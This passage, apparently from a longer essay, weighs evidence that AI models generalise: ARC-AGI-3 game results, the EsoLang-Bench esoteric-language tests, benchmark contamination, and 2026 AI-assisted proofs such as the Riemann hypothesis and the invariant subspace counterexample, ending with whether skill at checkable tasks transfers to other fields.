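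Astra may have become so good at learning such rules through targeted training. Lake and Baroni's transformer could work out the meanings of new words because it had trained on 100,000 similar puzzles, and a developer could prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 in a similar way, by generating thousands of small games with hidden rules. ARC Prize first released playable games in this format in July 2025, as a preview. When Astra came out, Chollet recalled predicting that a frontier model would master the test in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. It took a little over five months from the test's full launch. Heavy targeting could explain this, but so could general progress that was faster than he expected, and nobody outside OpenAI can check which it was.

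The annual competition is more informative because its entries are open. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available Chinese model, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Each agent tested guesses in short bursts of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files it could read later.

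So a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game and record them in writing. But one of the selected entries used weights trained by reinforcement learning, loaded after six hours, and the whole system was designed for this kind of game. The system combined learning during play with preparation beforehand, and Astra may well have done the same.

Human players prepare too. Someone who has spent years playing video games expects that pressing a key will move something and that a level has an exit. The sceptics' argument depends on how different a game can be from the practice games before a model fails at it. The hidden games partly test this. ARC Prize mentions a competitor who found that results on the public games did not predict results on the hidden ones well, so the two sets do differ. But they still share a grid, a handful of controls and a fixed way of scoring.

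### Programs in obscure languages

A programming language with few users offers another kind of unfamiliarity. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, took 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and had five models solve them in five languages that people invented mostly for amusement. In one of these, Brainfuck, a program is a string of symbols, of eight kinds, that move along a row of numbers and change them by one at a time. Python prints the letter A with `print("A")`. A Brainfuck program that does so is

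`++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`

The program sets the first number to 8, adds 8 to the second number eight times to make 64, adds one more, and prints A, the character whose code is 65. Programs in Whitespace, another of the languages, consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Programs in Shakespeare, a third, are written as dialogue in a play. All five languages can in principle compute anything that Python can.

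These languages are also very rare. In May 2026 the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare. The models received the documentation for each language, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the highest score was GPT-5.4's 11.2%, or nine problems, in Befunge-98, whose programs are laid out on a grid. It got this score when it could see the results of its failed attempts and revise them up to five times. No model solved any problems in Whitespace. Giving the models three worked examples raised their scores by 0.8 percentage points on average.

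Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse to leaving the training distribution. But Brainfuck is both less familiar than Python and harder to write, and the scores don't follow rarity very closely. Brainfuck has about 24 times as many projects as Befunge-98, yet the best score in Befunge-98 was nearly twice as high. Whitespace also has more projects than Befunge-98, but every model failed in it. A good Python programmer with a Brainfuck manual and five attempts might not solve many of the 80 problems either. Scores from such programmers would help separate the two explanations.

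Even so, the result counts against the view that those models had a general grasp of programming. Unlike the games, the test came with documentation that stated all the rules. The models already knew how to solve the problems in Python, but they mostly failed to apply the documented rules to solve them in the unfamiliar languages.

The result is also old by 2026 standards. Two of the five models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the ones that scored 0.2% and 0.4% on the games in March. Their failures in Brainfuck don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

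### How a test loses its novelty

Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions or answers get into the training data. Sharma and Chopra cite a study in which researchers wrote new questions to match GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions. In another study, changing only the order of the answers in a multiple-choice test cut scores by up to 13%.

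Sharma and Chopra expected their test to resist contamination because no company would have a commercial reason to train on languages nobody uses. That argument is less convincing now that the benchmark exists, because a company that wanted a high score could generate problems, run candidate programs and train on those that worked, as with the ARC puzzles. The problems and their test cases are also public. If a later model scores 90%, it would be worth testing that model on a language invented after its training ended.

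ARC Prize takes more precautions. It excludes scores on the public games from its official rankings, and it showed why by releasing a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It keeps 55 of the hidden games for the offline competition. It uses the other 55 to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the developers' own systems. Hiding the games protects against memorised answers but much less against practice, because developers who know the format can still practise on similar games.

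### What the games leave out

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reported.

One reason is that the games are tidy. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single careful experiment can show what a key does. Most practical work requires more evidence than that. For example, a shopkeeper who raises a price and sells less that week may have been unlucky with the weather. Every game also has a solution that some people can find in about 20 minutes, and the screen shows nearly everything that matters. Nobody in the games lies, changes their mind or wants something different from the player.

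The player has to discover the goal, but a goal always exists, and the game shows when the player has reached it. A scientist or a manager often has to decide which problem is worth working on and when a solution is good enough. The games also don't test whether a model can keep learning for months, since each one starts from scratch.

The test also measures efficiency narrowly. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides skill by both built-in knowledge and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves within the game. A model loses no points for training on trillions of words or for how long it thinks before each move. Astra matched people at learning from few actions, which is only one important part of learning efficiently.

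ARC Prize plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal writes that it will concentrate on tasks that require genuinely new ideas, and Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes its subject as open-ended innovation. That will be difficult to test with questions whose answers the designer already knows.

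## Newly proved theorems as evidence of generalisation

Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty. If a problem really is open, the training data cannot contain a proof of it, so a model that proves it has not copied the proof. In 2026, AI models proved hundreds of such theorems, including what had been the most famous unproved one in mathematics.

When a neural network proves a new theorem, its method may still be a mixture of old ones, and its skill may not extend beyond mathematics. The novelty of the theorem, the novelty of the method and the reach of the skill therefore have to be judged separately.

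A problem can also be listed as open when it has already been solved. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, many of them obscure. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, and that 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten more, but other people had already published the answers. Famous problems are much less likely to be wrongly listed as open, because specialists would know about a solution.

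### Hundreds of theorems in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 Lean files did not state the theorem claimed in the paper.

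People did little to steer most of this work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that most of the results each came from a single prompt. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check how many hints the other prompts contained.

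OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and fully solved roughly 6% of them. That is remarkable because specialists had failed to solve these problems, but the ones it solved may have been those closest to known methods. Voigt's small models likewise mostly solved problems close to their training programs.

### The Riemann hypothesis and after

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) explains it roughly this way in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number $x$ above 1 had a $1/\ln x$ chance of being prime, independently of the rest, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, which is 129 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the difference up to $n$ never grows much faster than $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1,000 when $n$ is a million.

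One of the October papers proved a weaker version, in which the difference is at most roughly $n^{7/8}$. For primes up to $10^{100}$, that allows a difference of about $10^{87.5}$, whereas the full hypothesis allows about $10^{50}$, but nobody had proved a limit with any power of $n$ below 1 before. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. The result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than the others.

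On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. There is no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several independent checkers had accepted every step.

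Alpöge guided this proof far more than anyone seems to have guided most of the October proofs. He worked with Claude for months, chose which ideas to combine and found the right setting for them. He wrote that, near the end, "Claude far outpaced me". Marcus (2026) concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have produced the proof alone.

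Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a Lean-checked proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but the new proofs show that no formula-like procedure can do the same for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the companies proved limits of different strengths, which suggests that they found different arguments.

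On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, and this time Claude had much less help. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic credited the work to an internal Claude model, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of that rotation. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that every linear transformation has an invariant subspace if the space is complex and has finitely many dimensions (at least two). Mathematicians had spent decades asking whether this is also true in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles behave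 much as usual. Claude showed that it is false there by building a transformation with no invariant subspace except the single point zero and the whole space.

In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built similar examples in spaces with a looser notion of length. But in 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville each claimed to have proved that no such example exists in Hilbert space. If Claude had followed the latest papers, it would have given the wrong answer.

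### What was new in the Riemann proof

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge described the proof's central idea. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

Stepanov's trick was to make each root count several times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats. In $(x-2)^5$, for example, the root 2 counts five times, so it has multiplicity five. Now suppose someone wants to limit the number of points of a certain kind, and manages to build a polynomial of degree 100 in which each of those points is a root of multiplicity five. There can then be at most $100/5 = 20$ such points. In general, with degree $D$ and multiplicity $m$, the number of points $N$ satisfies

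$$N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

so a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating. At $x = 2$, the polynomial $(x-2)^5$ and its first four derivatives are all zero. But there is no way to differentiate a whole number, so this method did not carry over to the original hypothesis. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift plays a role similar to one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or about 1,000 when $X$ is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

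Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both old. A simplified version of the problem, in which new ideas from Fourier analysis had worked, linked the two. Alpöge chose to pursue that link, and Claude proposed the length of the chain and much of what followed. Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October, so an OpenAI model may have supplied one of the ideas.

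This account comes from one participant, who works for Anthropic. Tao (2026) said only that, on a very early look, the proof seemed to use the full power of several modern branches of number theory (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

### Is it only recombination?

In February 2026, Marcus and his co-authors replied to the claim that AGI had arrived. Citing Tao, they wrote that AI solutions to Erdős problems mainly showed an ability to "rapidly search, recombine, and iterate over existing techniques", rather than new or general strategies for solving problems. In November, Marcus wrote that, as far as he had heard, the Riemann proof had introduced no new techniques either. It reminded him of Deep Blue, the computer that won at chess in 1997 by brute force and led to little else.

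Some of the later results fit this description. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, proved that solutions to the equations for a fluid without friction can "blow up" (reach infinite values in a finite time) when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The theorem is important, but the method was mostly known. Tao (2026) explains that they used a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It adds a small, fine ripple to a flow, and the larger motion amplifies the ripple until it dominates. Then it adds a still finer ripple, and so on. If each round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into twice the time of the first. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a rougher force, and the new proof made the force smooth.

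The October paper on the weaker Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. The number theorist Frank Calegari described the theorem as one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". So a result can surprise experts even if it builds on familiar methods.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also from October, is harder to describe as recombination. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to find even a slightly better approximate solution than known methods give. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes that specialists normally use. A code here is a way of writing information so that a few spot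 checks can reveal errors. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes this from messages she sent on the night of the release, so it was a first impression, but she knew the existing techniques very well.

*Brute force* also poorly describes at least one result. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is the transcript of a Claude agent that worked for three and a half hours in August on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are spread. Another copy of Claude had told it to develop a particular idea. In 54 messages, the agent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested.

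Trying combinations blindly would be hopeless anyway. If mathematicians knew 1,000 techniques and a proof needed 20 of them in the right order, there would be

$$1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$$

sequences to try. Anyone who recombines techniques successfully must have a good sense of which combinations are promising, and much of a mathematician's skill consists of this.

People also recombine existing ideas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March interview in which Tao said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection is a recombination of existing ideas, and mathematicians evidently value it anyway.

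But people have also invented concepts that changed what later mathematicians could do, as Évariste Galois did when he used groups to study equations. If models only combined other people's concepts, that would be a real limit. Moshkovitz's "bizarre code" might be a counterexample, depending on whether anyone else finds a use for it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof, so it may take that long to find out whether it contains anything comparable.

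Sceptics who object that these proofs only recombine known techniques concede part of the older case against neural networks, which was that they could not handle new combinations. The first networks tested on SCAN could not combine "jump" with "twice". A system that combines techniques from distant parts of mathematics to prove what experts could not is handling far harder combinations. Sceptics can still say that every technique was in the training data, but that no longer implies that a network will fail on hard new problems.

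### Answers that a computer can check

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in every 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is

$$1 - 0.999^{5{,}000} = 99.3\%$$

A proof checker can identify which attempts succeeded, so that training can reinforce them. Without one, somebody would have to read thousands of plausible answers to find the few good ones, and might choose wrongly.

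A proof checker also can reward a model only for what it checks. Lean checks that each step of a proof follows, but not whether the paper is clear. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. According to Torres, a study of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction, found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it. So even within mathematics, models have been much less reliable at the parts of the work that no program can score. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI may have put little effort into the writing, and human papers can be unreadable too.

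De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the unreadable parts matter most, because a proof must give people insight and the AI proofs have not yet done so. On this view, Alpöge and Claude have established that the Riemann hypothesis is true but have not yet supplied what mathematicians wanted from a proof. If explaining is one of the cognitive tasks that mathematicians do, a machine that can't explain its results can't do all of their work.

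### Beyond mathematics

Marcus doubts that skill at proving theorems will transfer to other fields. The Riemann proof relied on Lean and its library Mathlib, which holds over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing equivalent. Williams thinks models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

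Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, draws a more alarming conclusion from much the same premise. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this includes improving AI. Yudkowsky and Marcus agree that testing matters, and disagree mainly about how much of the world can be tested.

None of the three cites an experiment that measures how much training on checkable problems helps with uncheckable ones. The October release shows that the skill is broad within mathematics, so Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue, which could only play chess, is weak. ARC-AGI-3 shows that frontier models can also do well outside mathematics, but its games score the player automatically, so they don't test whether skill transfers to tasks that have no automatic check.

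Fields also differ in how quickly and reliably results can be checked. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds. A doctor may learn after some months that a patient has recovered, but the patient might have recovered without the treatment. A contract negotiator may never find out whether the other side would have accepted less. If models depend on quick and reliable scores, their progress should be slower in medicine than in programming, and slower still in negotiation.
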